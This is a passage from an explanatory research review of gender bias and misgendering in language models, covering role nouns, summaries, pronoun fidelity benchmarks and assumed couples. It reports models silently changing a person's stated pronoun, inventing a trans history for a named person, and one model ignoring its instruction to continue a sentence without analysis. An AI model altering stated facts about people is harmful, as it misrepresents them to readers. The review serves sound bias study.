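Both explanations predict the same order of noun categories, so a useful test would compare a model before and after its training as a helpful and harmless assistant. Some open models allow this comparison because their developers release both versions.

Let *o* be the gendering rate for occupations and *k* the rate for kinship terms, with 1 for the earlier version and 2 for the later one. The extra benefit to occupations is

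(*o*₁ − *o*₂) − (*k*₁ − *k*₂)

If the error rate fell from 50% to 20% for occupations and from 70% to 60% for kinship terms (invented figures), occupations would have improved by 20 points more, which would support Kotek and colleagues' hypothesis. If the earlier version already made many more errors with "husband" than with "plumber", and both rates then fell by about the same amount, there would be no difference in improvement for the hypothesis to explain.

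Researchers could also compare occupations that appear in the classic tests, such as "secretary", with the many jobs that people associate just as strongly with women but that the tests omit. A remedy aimed at the tests should help most with the jobs in them. If models do equally well on the omitted jobs, either the remedy helped with all occupations or there was no remedy.

Trinley and colleagues recorded the pronoun to which each of ten open models assigned the highest probability for an occupation with no other context. For eleven jobs, running alphabetically from accountant to cashier, the pronoun depended much more on the model than on the job. The larger Llama model gave "she" for cashier and "they" for the other ten. The smaller Llama gave "he" for nine of the jobs, both Gemma models gave "he" for all eleven, and one of the OLMo models gave "she" for every job except carpenter.

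The larger Llama could be predicting "they" after an occupation because it was trained against bias about jobs. To find out, researchers could check what it predicts after "the husband" and "Mrs. Thompson". If it also predicts "they" there, the neutral wording isn't specific to occupations.

### When models revise "fireman"

Watson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models have learned neutral language for jobs. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo to revise sentences containing role nouns, which are words for what a person does.

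The researchers used 50 sets of role nouns, each with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral form, such as "fireman", "firewoman" and "firefighter". They took 527 sentences from "About Me" pages on personal websites and made three versions of each, one for every form of the noun. Each prompt introduced the writer of the page as a friend, and gave the friend's gender or pronouns in one of three ways:

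| What the prompt does | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses a pronoun | "My friend is writing his 'About Me' page" |
| Declares the pronouns | "My friend who uses he/him pronouns is writing..." |
| Declares the gender | "My friend who is a man is writing..." |

The introductions also had versions for a woman or "she" and for a nonbinary person or "they", making nine in total and 9 × 527 × 3 = 14,229 prompts.

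All four models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, mostly with neutral terms. They sometimes avoided all three forms, as when "outdoorsman" became "outdoor enthusiast", and 95.7% of these alternatives were also neutral.

Declaring the friend's gender or pronouns led to more revisions than just using a pronoun. In one pair of prompts, the model kept "fireman" when the introduction used a pronoun and changed it to "firefighter" when the introduction declared the same pronouns. Watson and colleagues estimated these effects with a logistic regression, a model of how each feature of a prompt changes the odds of a revision. Converting their coefficients into ratios shows how many times higher the odds were than when the prompt only used a pronoun:

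| Model | Pronouns declared | Gender declared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.6 | 3.6 |

If a model would otherwise revise 10% of the nouns, multiplying the odds of revision by 11 raises the share to 55%, and multiplying them by 2.6 raises it to 22%. The ratios cover every kind of revision. Most replacements were neutral, but declaring a gender also led to more revisions that introduced a gendered noun.

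### Does this support the hypothesis?

Watson and colleagues' results make it plausible that models have learned from training to use neutral words for jobs. The web pages were probably in the models' training data, and the original sentences contained more gendered role nouns than neutral ones. A model that only reproduced its training data should have moved towards the gendered forms, but these models moved towards the neutral ones.

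The models' explanations also resemble the arguments for inclusive language. When the models replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one, 58% of their explanations mentioned inclusiveness or a related idea if the prompt had declared the friend's pronouns, compared with 43% if it had only used them. Kotek, Dockum and Sun's results suggest that these explanations may not reveal the true cause, but the models have clearly learned that people connect neutral nouns with inclusion.

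However, the results don't show where this habit came from. Watson and colleagues expected it to result from value alignment (training meant to make models follow human values), but they didn't test the same models before that training. Campaigners have promoted neutral job titles for more than 50 years, so models could also have learned the habit from style guides and the many people who write "firefighter".

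WinoBias and Winogender are unlikely to be the reason models use "firefighter" rather than "fireman". Both keep the occupation the same and vary the pronoun, so using the neutral title doesn't improve a model's score. If training did produce this tendency, developers must have aimed at inclusive wording more generally.

The study also can't show that the habit is limited to role nouns, because it covers nothing else. A fair comparison would give the same models sentences with "husband", "wife" and "spouse". If the models kept "husband" but changed "fireman", that would look like the pattern Kotek and colleagues describe. It could also be sensible editing, because changing "my husband" to "my spouse" removes something the writer chose to say about a particular person.

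Even with role nouns, stereotypes affected the revisions. Watson and colleagues measured how feminine each sentence was by adding "I am a" and comparing the probabilities that a language model gave to "woman" and "man":

femininity = *p*(woman) ÷ (*p*(woman) + *p*(man))

The four models were more likely to replace a feminine noun when the rest of the sentence suggested a man, but they didn't do the same for masculine nouns in sentences that suggested a woman. Watson and colleagues think the models may treat masculine nouns as suitable for everyone, as English speakers long did.

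The results for "they" differ from the rewrite about Mrs. Thompson. In the regression, GPT-4o's odds of replacing a gendered noun were more than 20 times as high when the friend was nonbinary or went by "they" as when the friend's gender matched the noun. The pronoun led GPT-4o to change the noun, whereas in ProText it kept the title "Mrs." and changed the pronoun to fit. Declarations can't explain all of this difference, since some of Watson and colleagues' prompts only used "their". But those prompts asked for a revision of a single sentence, where each word is more prominent than in a message being turned into a news report. A title before a surname is also harder to replace than "fireman".

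### Where occupations still bring stereotypes

When models complete a text instead of revising it, occupations don't seem to fare so well. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared the pronouns that 22 models generated for stereotypically female and male jobs. Almost all used "she" too often for the female jobs and mostly "he" for the male ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash (the predecessor of the Gemini model in ProText) each used "she" in over 45% of completions about stereotypically female jobs and "he" in less than 4%.

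These rates don't contradict ProText's ranking, because the models might have done even worse with "wife" or "Mrs.". They show that "fewest errors" is relative, since a model can have a strong stereotype about nurses and still add fewer pronouns for nurses than for wives.

Stereotypes about jobs also appear in summaries. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published by the nonprofit AI Forensics in February 2026, audits the model that summarises notifications, messages and emails on Apple devices. The model runs on the device itself and has about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it much smaller than the models behind the leading chat assistants.

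To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers wrote short texts about two people with different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. A text might mention a surgeon and a nurse and then refer to "she". A faithful summary would leave open who "she" is, but 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two people. Of those, 67% followed gender stereotypes, for example by making "she" the nurse.

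Multiplying the percentages gives the results for all the summaries:

- about 52% attached the pronoun to the stereotypical person (0.77 × 0.67);
- about 25% attached it to the other person (0.77 × 0.33);
- 23% kept the ambiguity.

If each text pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, a model that picked one of the two people at random would match the stereotype half the time. If the model followed the stereotype in a share *q* of its choices and guessed in the rest, the 67% match rate gives *q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ 2 = 0.67, so *q* is 34%. Stereotypes would then explain about a third of the choices rather than two-thirds. In the other two-thirds, the model's fault would be choosing a person at all.

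### How far the Apple result reaches

AI Forensics' test is closer to Kotek, Dockum and Sun's ambiguous sentences than to ProText. The Apple model was given text with two people and a pronoun that could refer to either, so its error was attributing an action to one of them, not adding or changing a pronoun. A summary that says the nurse made a mistake when it might have been the surgeon may have the facts wrong even if it gets everyone's gender right.

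Training on WinoBias might even encourage this error. Each WinoBias sentence has a right answer, so a model does well by always linking the pronoun to someone. Doing the same is harmful when the text is ambiguous.

The texts were also artificial, which AppleInsider considers the biggest flaw in the research. According to AppleInsider, AI Forensics acknowledges that it built them to probe particular biases and that real notifications may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. In messages between people who know each other, the context usually makes it clear who "she" is, so a much smaller share of real summaries will contain this error. Even a rare error would affect many people, though, because the feature runs on hundreds of millions of devices and users don't have to ask for a summary.

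The researchers accessed the model through their own app, built with Apple's developer tools, so their results should apply most directly to other apps built with those tools. Neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports a reply from Apple.

Reports differ on the size of the audit. AI Forensics' project page gives 70,000 professional scenarios. AppleInsider and the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), in its digest of a story from the news site EUobserver, both describe an analysis of over 10,000 summaries. The Decoder gives more than 10,000 summaries for the whole investigation and more than 70,000 scenarios for this part of it. These can't both be complete counts.

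The smaller figure may leave out the professional scenarios. A separate test of ethnicity produced 8,000 summaries (200 news stories, each in four versions, with ten summaries per version), and another test used 900 scenarios about topics such as religion and disability. With some further tests on news headlines, the total could easily pass 10,000.

The difference between 10,000 and 70,000 summaries hardly affects the precision of the 77%. If each summary were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points with the smaller number and 0.3 points with the larger. The variety of the texts matters more, because the model may make the same mistake in thousands of scenarios that share a few sentence patterns.

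The audit also allows a rough comparison between occupations and other subjects. The model invented a connection in 15% of the 900 social scenarios, compared with 77% for professions. In one scenario, a text mentioned two clients and a positive test result, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Of the connections the model invented in social scenarios, 72% followed a stereotype, slightly more than the 67% for professions.

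If developers had protected occupations better than other subjects, the rate for professions should have been the lower one, but it was 77%, compared with 15%. This difference may come from the pronoun and have little to do with jobs, because readers tend to connect a pronoun with somebody, while a text about "one of two clients" explicitly leaves open which one is meant.

Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about a third as many parameters, invented a connection in only 6% of the social scenarios. Small models can therefore avoid many of these errors. This comparison covers only the social scenarios, although press coverage can give the impression that it also includes the professions.

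The result is also specific to one company and one generation of its model. OpenAI and Google may have trained the models in ProText differently from Apple's. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple has since announced new models. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple developed them partly by distillation, training them on Gemini's output. They could therefore behave more like Google's models than the Apple model AI Forensics tested did.

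### One sentence about a customer

When a model follows stereotypes about jobs, a small change in the text can override them. Kumar and colleagues tested five open models: GPT OSS 20B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They removed the pronoun from each WinoPron sentence and told the model to fill the gap with a masculine or feminine pronoun. The sentence about the mechanic, for example, became "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair".

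The sentence doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender. The researchers repeated each prompt to estimate how often the model chose the feminine pronoun, and reversed the order of the two options in half of the runs. They compared these rates with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, which were available for 279 of the 360 templates.

In isolated sentences, four of the five models chose feminine pronouns more often for roles that people rate as more feminine. The fifth, Gemma, showed no significant correlation. Half of the roles are participants such as "customer" rather than occupations, so the result concerns stereotypes about roles in general.

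Most of the models Kumar and colleagues tested still followed stereotypes on sentences from WinoPron, which is based on Winogender. This is some evidence against the idea that developers have trained models to pass the classic tests. But Winogender tests whether models can tell whom a pronoun refers to, while Kumar and colleagues tested which pronoun models would write, so a model could have learned the first skill without the second.

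The researchers then added a sentence in front that described the same mechanic and customer but used a pronoun for the customer, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that her car would be ready". The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, so the added sentence shouldn't change the answer.

The customer's pronoun changed the models' answers considerably. The correlation with stereotypes remained significant only for Llama when the customer was "he", and it was weaker than before. All five models tended to repeat the customer's gender, and "her" changed their answers more than a masculine pronoun did. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's.

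As a control, Kumar and colleagues also tried unrelated sentences without pronouns. These had much smaller effects overall, so the extra length isn't the main cause. (Llama was again an exception, since its answers to individual sentences changed about as much with the unrelated text.)

### What it means to rely on a stereotype

Saying that a model "relies on stereotypes" can mean that it has learned to associate mechanics with men, or that this association determines what it writes in a particular text. Kumar and colleagues' results are consistent with the first claim for most of the models, but whether the second is true depends on the surrounding words. The researchers describe the models' apparent reliance on stereotypes as possibly shallow.

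A correlation can disappear even if the association remains. Suppose the stereotype changes the log-odds of "she" by −1 for a mechanic and +1 for a nurse. Without other influences, the model writes "she" for 27% of mechanics and 73% of nurses. If "her" in the previous sentence adds 4 to both log-odds, the figures become 95% and 99%. The association is as strong as before, but it now changes the output by only four percentage points, which would be hard to detect with a limited number of runs.

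This can't be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues used a statistical method, Contextuality-by-Default, to check whether the context merely shifted each sentence's answers. In 19% to 52% of the 180 sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers depended on the customer's pronoun in a way that such shifts could not explain. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model has no stable bias that context raises or lowers, and that it forms a new one in each setting.

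The effect of occupational stereotypes may also be smaller than the word "bias" suggests. Even in isolated sentences, the order of the two pronouns in the prompt generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did. A model forced to choose between "he" and "she" has to give a gender when it might otherwise have avoided one, so a weak preference can look like a firm assumption.

ProText's texts are much longer than one sentence, yet the pronouns that GPT-4o and Gemini added still followed stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues found that context weakens the effect of stereotypes. The two findings may be compatible, because most ProText messages concern only the protagonist and the writer, so they rarely contain another person's "he" or "she" for the model to repeat. Stereotypes may have their greatest effect when the text offers no other clue.

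The message about the social worker does contain such a clue, since it calls the grandmother "her". Kumar and colleagues' results make it more plausible that Gemini carried over the grandmother's gender. The error would then have little to do with social work. Messages about families and offices often mention several people, so ProText may overstate the role of stereotypes in everyday rewriting and understate the confusion between people. (Other people's pronouns can also displace a pronoun that the text has stated, which is a different error.)

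For the same reason, the low error rate for occupations might not hold in such messages. If a model tends to repeat the nearest pronoun, "the plumber" in a message about somebody's sister could become "she" more often than "the plumber" alone becomes "he". Words such as "husband" should be less prone to this error, because their meaning rules out "she" for most readers. Occupations could therefore lose part of their advantage over kinship terms in texts with several people, or at least produce a different mix of errors.

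### Can a remedy cover more than jobs?

Developers can reduce bias for several kinds of noun at once. *Acmite* (2026) describes a training method that uses examples of neutral answers. An AI auditor rewrites these answers if they introduce a gender that the task doesn't need or assign roles and traits by gender, whatever noun the text uses. In one case study, the untreated model made a CEO male and an assistant female, while the treated model kept both jobs but didn't mention gender. In another, about a couple living far apart, the treated model didn't use gender to decide who should move or look after the children.

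These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the method works, but they show that a remedy can apply to family life as well as to work. The untreated model's answer about the CEO is recent evidence that not all models have lost their stereotypes about jobs.

Sitaram and colleagues' guardrails are stronger evidence that a remedy can work widely, since they reduced misgendering in meeting summaries across 42 languages and dialects. English marks gender mainly in pronouns, while French and Arabic also mark it through agreement on words such as adjectives. A remedy that worked only for a few English words would have failed in most of the 42 languages and dialects.

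Success with guardrails, even in many languages, doesn't show that training on occupations would improve a model's treatment of kinship terms. People in meetings often use names and job titles but have less reason to mention a husband or a mother. Guardrails also constrain a model while it is in use, whereas Kotek and colleagues' hypothesis concerns what it learned in training.

A guardrail could still help test the hypothesis without access to anyone's training. Researchers could add an instruction to ProText's two prompts, such as "keep each person's pronouns and don't add a gender", and compare the error rates with and without it. If errors with "husband" and "Mrs." fell to the level of "plumber", the models would already be able to write neutrally about everyone, but wouldn't always do so without being told. If a large gap remained, the gender in the words themselves would be a better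 explanation than a gap in the developers' training.

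## When does a model override a gender that the text has stated?

Models seldom override a stated gender when the text is about one person and nothing in it clashes with the stated pronoun. Most ProText messages meet both conditions, and the models made errors in fewer than 5% of rewrites when the source used "he" or "she". Other studies found much higher error rates when a person's name suggests a different pronoun, when the text mentions somebody else, or when the stated pronoun is rare, such as "xe".

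ProText does include one kind of clash. In 40 of its 90 occupation texts with "he" or "she", the job suggests the other pronoun, as when a writer calls a plumber "she". Kotek and colleagues don't report these texts separately, but given the 5% ceiling, the error rate there would be about 11% at most, even if all the errors fell in those 40 texts (0.05 × 90 ÷ 40). The scoring rule misses some changes because it lets "he" become "they", as happened to the florist, but the two models can't often have turned a female plumber into a man.

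Names are a harder test because they suggest a gender more strongly than most jobs do, but ProText has no examples of women's names with "he" or men's names with "she".

### Names that clash with the pronoun

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs in MISGENDERED+, an update of the MISGENDERED benchmark, on five models as of July 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen Turbo and Qwen2.5 72B.

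One part of the benchmark works like a quiz. The model reads a short text such as "Abigail was very outgoing. She likes swimming", and has to choose the person's most likely gender identity from "male", "female" and "non-binary". The question tells it to go by the pronouns. Each set of pronouns appears 600 times with men's names, 600 times with women's names and 600 times with neutral names (20 names in 30 sentences). The table gives the share of correct answers for the clashing pairs:

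| Model | "He" with a woman's name | "She" with a man's name | Newer pronouns with a woman's name | Newer pronouns with a man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% | 97.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8% | 81.9% | 98.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 91.5% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

(The last two columns probably include "they". They cover nine sets of pronouns, and the benchmark has only eight newer ones.)

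Every model scored above 90% when the name matched the pronoun, so mismatches between name and pronoun caused most of these errors. GPT-4o was barely affected. Claude Sonnet 4, a model of similar strength, got only 250 of the 600 items (42%) right when a woman's name went with "he". Those items reuse the same 20 names, but even if we count only the names as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 63%, far below the model's 91.5% for men's names with "she".

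This weakness barely shows in the summary scores. Tang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6% on mismatched items as a whole. But 10,800 of the 13,200 mismatched items use newer pronouns, and only 600 pair "he" with a woman's name, so a model could fail all 600 and still score over 95%.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 did worst with women called "he", while Qwen Turbo did worse with men called "she", so no single bias explains the whole table. Three of the models also made many errors when a man's name was paired with a newer pronoun, but hardly any when a woman's name was. For those three, a man's name seems to suggest a gender more firmly than a woman's name does, unless the competing pronoun is "he".

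The scores don't show which wrong answer a model chose. Claude Sonnet 4 may have relied on the name and answered "female", or it may have taken the clash as a sign that the person was non-binary. Either answer would be a guess. The answer key also counts everyone who goes by "he" as male and everyone who goes by "xe" as non-binary, which isn't true of all the people who use those pronouns.

### Sophia and "his" book

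Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes changes a stated pronoun when it continues a text. Wrong quiz answers alone wouldn't show this. The 22-model study *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* gave models the beginning of a sentence and asked them to continue it. One beginning described Sophia as an author "best known for his book". Claude Sonnet 4 repeated the sentence with "her book" and continued with "she". According to GIFI, the model often made such corrections.

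Given the same sentence, DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, discussed the mismatch between "Sophia" and "his" and tried to correct or justify it, although its instructions were to continue the sentence without analysing it. The researchers left it out of their main comparison because it did this so often.

Claude's change is understandable, since most people called Sophia go by "she" and a human editor who saw a single "his" might well suspect a typing error. But a careful editor would ask the writer. Claude's version removes the only evidence that Sophia goes by "he", so anyone who reads only the new text has no reason to question it.

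Averages can also hide such cases in GIFI, which has 200 prompts for each set of pronouns, 50 of them with a woman's name. A model that continued "he" correctly in 90% of the 200 "he" prompts could have failed in 40% of those with a woman's name (20 of 50), if all its errors were in that group.

### Elizabeth, whose pronouns are "he/him/his"

A typing error is less likely when the text declares someone's pronouns outright. Subramonian and colleagues gave such declarations to six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families, and had them continue the text.

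Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations. Half followed MISGENDERED texts, which contain a name and a declaration. The other half followed texts about occupations from a dataset called RUFF, which state the pronoun only by using it. The readers noted whether each continuation used the right pronoun, used a wrong one anywhere or avoided pronouns, and whether it contained unprompted gendered words. On a sample of 200 that both read, they agreed on the pronoun 96% of the time and on the gendered words 98%.

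In one text, Elizabeth goes by "he" and has published a book. The smaller OLMo model wrote that Elizabeth was a girl, then said that "he/him/his" were probably a boy's pronouns. The larger Mixtral model first asked that "his chosen name" be used, but then switched to "she" and mentioned three times that Elizabeth was trans or had transitioned.

The text doesn't describe Elizabeth as trans. The model seems to have invented a history that reconciles the name with the pronoun. In a summary of a real message, such a detail could be false or, if true, could reveal something Elizabeth had chosen not to mention. A score based only on pronouns would miss this problem if the model had kept writing "he".

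Newer pronouns also affected what models wrote about. When the smaller Mixtral model continued a text about Bralyn, a diligent person who goes by "xe", it got the pronoun right but shifted the topic to gender, placing Bralyn at a school that taught that there are only two genders.

The MISGENDERED texts led to more of these unprompted gendered words than the RUFF texts did. This fits ProText, where names brought more errors than occupations. However, the MISGENDERED texts also declare the person's pronouns, which makes gender the topic and could prompt a model to write "girl" or "transgender" whatever the person is called. To isolate the effect of names, researchers would have to declare the pronouns of a nurse and a plumber in the same way.

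The problem also occurred in the occupation texts. One referred to a nurse as "he", and the smaller OLMo model continued it by explaining that a nurse need not be female and "could be a male person".

### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Subramonian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a gap-filling test, which counts the most probable pronoun as the model's answer, gives the same result as a test of free writing. They adapted three datasets for both tests, for instance by cutting a text off just before its gap.

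The two tests gave different verdicts on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% when the stated pronoun was "xe". There are several reasons.

The first is chance. A model that writes freely usually picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. If *P*(*p*) is the probability of pronoun *p* at the point where a pronoun is due, and *p*\* is the pronoun that wins the gap test, the writing test gives a different pronoun with probability

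δ = 1 − *P*(*p*\*) ÷ Σ *P*(*p*)

where the sum covers all the pronouns that would fit. Suppose "he" has 70% of the total, "she" 20% and "they" 10%. The gap test picks "he" every time, but the model writes something else 30% of the time. A model can therefore pass the gap test and still misgender the person in nearly a third of its texts.

The words after the gap also affect the result, because a gap test multiplies the probability of each pronoun by the probability of the rest of the sentence after that pronoun. Suppose a model would write "she" with probability 0.5 and "he" with probability 0.4, but gives the rest of the sentence twice the probability after "he". The version with "he" then scores 1.6 times as high as the version with "she", although the model might never have produced that sentence in free writing.

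Some disagreements come from the automatic scoring of free text, which checks only the first pronoun. One continuation about a dietitian who goes by "he" said that people are better at writing things down than at remembering "them". The program counted "them" as misgendering, though it referred to the things. The program also counts a text with no pronouns as correct and misses any error after a correct first pronoun.

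Agreement on about 80% of items is less impressive than it sounds, because two tests that each pass 90% of items would agree on 82% of them even if their results were completely unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). The correlation between the two tests was close to zero for MISGENDERED and moderate (0.40 to 0.76) for the third dataset, TANGO, where the researchers built the gaps from sentences the models had written.

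These results make Claude Sonnet 4's quiz scores weaker evidence of how it behaves when rewriting text. The Sophia example is only one case, but it is more useful here because the model was writing.

### One sentence about somebody else

The RUFF dataset comes from Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. They wanted to know whether models that repeat a stated pronoun have really connected it with the person. Their texts have up to three parts:

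1. An introduction gives someone a pronoun. An accountant has eaten a big meal, so "her" stomach is full.
2. Up to five further sentences describe another person with a different pronoun. A taxpayer needed coffee because "their" day had started early.
3. A final sentence returns to the first person, with a gap. Someone asks the accountant about ___ charges for preparing tax returns.

The right answer is "her", and people find this easy. The two who tried 600 such items each got 99.8% right.

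The researchers tested 37 model versions from nine families on texts about 60 occupations. When the texts included no sentences about somebody else, all the models did better than chance, and the best reached about 95% accuracy. They were most accurate with "he", then "she", and least accurate with "they" and "xe". Adding a single sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

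After that, the results depended on the type of model. Decoder-only models, the type behind today's chat assistants, process text from left to right and predict the next word. Their accuracy fell steadily with each added sentence. With five added sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four pronouns. Encoder-only models, which use the words on both sides of the gap, partly recovered after the first added sentence. One of them, MosaicBERT, still scored 87% with five, although it is about 500 times smaller than the largest Llama 2 model.

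Gautam and colleagues then asked whether the models had copied the other person's pronoun or fallen back on a stereotype. They first recorded which pronoun each model preferred for the final sentence on its own, usually "he". A model that wrote "their" for the accountant had copied the taxpayer's pronoun, while one that wrote "his" had probably returned to its default. They left out items where copying and defaulting would produce the same pronoun. In decoder-only models, copying accounted for a growing share of the errors as the text got longer, levelling off just below 85%. Larger models generally made a greater share of their errors by copying and a smaller share by defaulting.

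The design can't quite establish that models repeat the nearest pronoun, though this looks like strong evidence that they do. The right answer is always the first pronoun in the text, so a program that always returned the first pronoun would score 100% without linking any pronoun to a person. The other person's pronoun is both the most recent and, in the longer texts, the most frequent, so either property could cause the errors. Putting the accountant's sentence second in half of the texts would help to separate these explanations.

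The results are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current assistants are far better at following who is who in a text, so a drop of 34 points is weak evidence about them. Later studies do suggest that the tendency persisted after Llama 2. Kumar and colleagues found that newer open models often gave a mechanic the customer's gender, though the mechanic in their sentences had no stated pronoun to override. Subramonian and colleagues noticed the reverse, with the worker's pronoun spreading to the other person. In the texts they read, a doctor who went by "she" would talk to a patient who was also "she", and a programmer who went by "xe" might have a boss who did too. They had left RUFF's sentences about other people out of their test because their automatic scoring couldn't handle them.

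In its gap-filling task, MISGENDERED+ declared a person's pronouns and tested each model with and without worked examples. The examples helped most with newer pronouns, but accuracy on "he" fell with them in four of the five models, from 88.8% to 76.3% for Qwen Turbo and from 96.3% to 93.3% for GPT-4o. If the examples featured people with other pronouns, they may have affected the models in the same way as RUFF's sentences about the taxpayer.

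Kotek and colleagues mention that models sometimes confuse the protagonist's gender with that of other people in a text. ProText can't be used to measure how often this happens in rewriting, because they left out texts with other people in them after their writers found the instructions confusing. Ordinary emails often mention two or three people, so the error rate of under 5% may underestimate the rate for emails.

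### Assumed couples

Kotek and colleagues conclude that, where a text stated someone's gender, models changed it only to fit heteronormative assumptions, meaning the expectation that a couple consists of a man and a woman. They give three examples:

- Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", who comes home from work. GPT-4o's news report says that "her husband" arrived, which makes Eli a woman.
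- A writer tells a friend that Emma has broken up with them. Gemini's version calls Emma "his partner".
- A writer is about to marry Kelsey and looks forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini jokes that Kelsey will "make an honest man out of me".

In these examples, the models added a gender that the text had left open, which is not quite the same as overriding a stated one. The quoted parts of the messages contain no pronoun for Eli and no clue to the gender of the two writers. Where the text did state a gender, as with "her" for Kelsey, the joke kept it.

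Eli's case comes closest to an override, because the name suggests a man. But having a husband suggests a woman, so a model might go either way. Suppose that 99 in 100 people called Eli are men, and that a woman is 100 times as likely as a man to have a husband (both figures are invented). The name gives odds of 99 to 1 that Eli is a man. Having a husband divides those odds by 100, making them almost even, so "her" isn't an absurd guess. But GPT-4o didn't need to guess, because "Thompson's husband" would have suited a news report just as well.

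The same models could avoid the assumption. GPT-4o wrote "their engagement to Joselyn" about a writer in almost the same position as Kelsey's partner. One pair of examples can't show whether the model, the prompt or chance caused the difference.

It is hard to say how common these errors are because they belong to a mixed group of side observations. That group makes up 2.2% of the data, or about 56 of the 2,560 rewrites, and is excluded from the main error rates. Eli wasn't the protagonist, because the noun under test was "husband".

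The 2.2% share may understate the problem, because few of the texts mention a couple. The 130 kinship texts use 15 terms, or about nine texts per term. If "husband", "wife", "partner" and "spouse" are as common as the average term, they appear in about 35 texts, which produced about 140 rewrites. If a quarter of the 56 cases came from those texts, their error rate would be 10%, which is the rate that matters for someone in a same-sex couple.

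These examples don't show whether the assumption is strong enough to override a stated pronoun. A message that called Eli "he" and mentioned a husband would test that. If GPT-4o then wrote "her husband", it would have changed the stated gender to fit the assumption. If it kept "his husband", the assumption would matter only when the writer doesn't state the gender.

### "They" and newer pronouns

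Models are least likely to keep using the pronouns a text has stated when those pronouns are newer ones, such as "xe" or "thon". GIFI used 200 sentence beginnings, each in 11 versions with different pronouns, and measured how often the continuation used the same pronouns. Most of the large models were more than 90% accurate with "he" and "she". The best models also exceeded 90% with "they", but mid-ranked models reached only 60% to 80%. Accuracy was lowest for the newer pronouns, though models did better with "xe", "ze" and "ey" than with "ae", "co", "e", "thon" and "vi".

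When models replaced a newer pronoun, most chose "he" or "she" rather than "they". The models tended to change "xe" and "ze" to "she", and "ae", "co" and "thon" to "he". Gemini 1.5 Flash used "they" more often than any other model. Using "they" is a milder error under ProText's rule, which accepts neutral pronouns, but it still discards the person's own pronoun.

The study states that even the most advanced models rarely exceeded 50% on newer pronouns, but its averages suggest that the best ones did better. GPT-4o averaged 73% over all 11 pronoun sets. Even if it scored 100% on "he", "she" and "they", it must have averaged about 63% on the other eight ((11 × 0.73 − 3) ÷ 8). The same calculation gives at least 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.

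Both figures are still far below what the same two models achieved in MISGENDERED+. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o filled gaps correctly at least 95% of the time for every newer pronoun, and Claude Sonnet 4 at least 92%. In the 2023 original, the average was about 8%. Models have improved since then, but the size of the measured improvement depends on the test.

One reason for the difference is that MISGENDERED+ lists all the forms of a pronoun in advance, such as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", so the model only has to choose the one that fits the grammar. In a GIFI prompt, a janitor has become known for "aer" debut novel, and the model has to work out the pronoun's other forms.

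The other reason is that a gap needs a pronoun, while free text doesn't. Asked to continue a sentence about an auditor who goes by "e", GPT-4o wrote that "the auditor" would provide feedback independently. This reads well and misgenders nobody, but GIFI counts it as a failure. Nearly half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronoun, which explains much of its low score. ProText would pass all of them. Low GIFI scores therefore combine two behaviours, replacing a pronoun and avoiding it, and only replacing it is an override. Avoidance can still be unfair if a model uses pronouns freely for everyone except people who go by "xe".

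Some failures were due to errors in the test. In a maths problem from the same study, someone buys books and then "vi sells vir back". The "vir" should be "them", meaning the books, so an automatic pronoun swap had evidently replaced the wrong word. DeepSeek R1 produced a long passage about whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typing error, which was partly understandable given the garbled sentence.

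DeepSeek-V3's errors in MISGENDERED+ also seem to come more from the task than from the pronouns. Without worked examples, it filled only 21% of the gaps for "he" correctly, compared with 70% for "thon". With examples, its score for "he" rose to 78%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little English. But it correctly answered every quiz question about a man referred to as "he", so it can interpret the pronoun. It probably failed to identify what kind of answer the task required.

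### Tracking a person or copying a cue

A model that keeps track of people would connect "she" with the firefighter and reuse it, whatever else the text contains. A model that copies would repeat the nearest word that indicates a gender. In most ProText messages, both strategies give the right answer, so a low error rate there can't distinguish between them. The harder cases can:

| Case | Stated pronoun | Nearest cue | What models chose |
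|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant ("her"), then a taxpayer ("their") | "her" | The taxpayer's "their" | Often "their", in older models |
| Sophia, known for "his" book | "his" | "his" | "her" |
| Elizabeth, whose pronouns are "he/him/his" | "he" | The model's own "his" | "his", then "she" |
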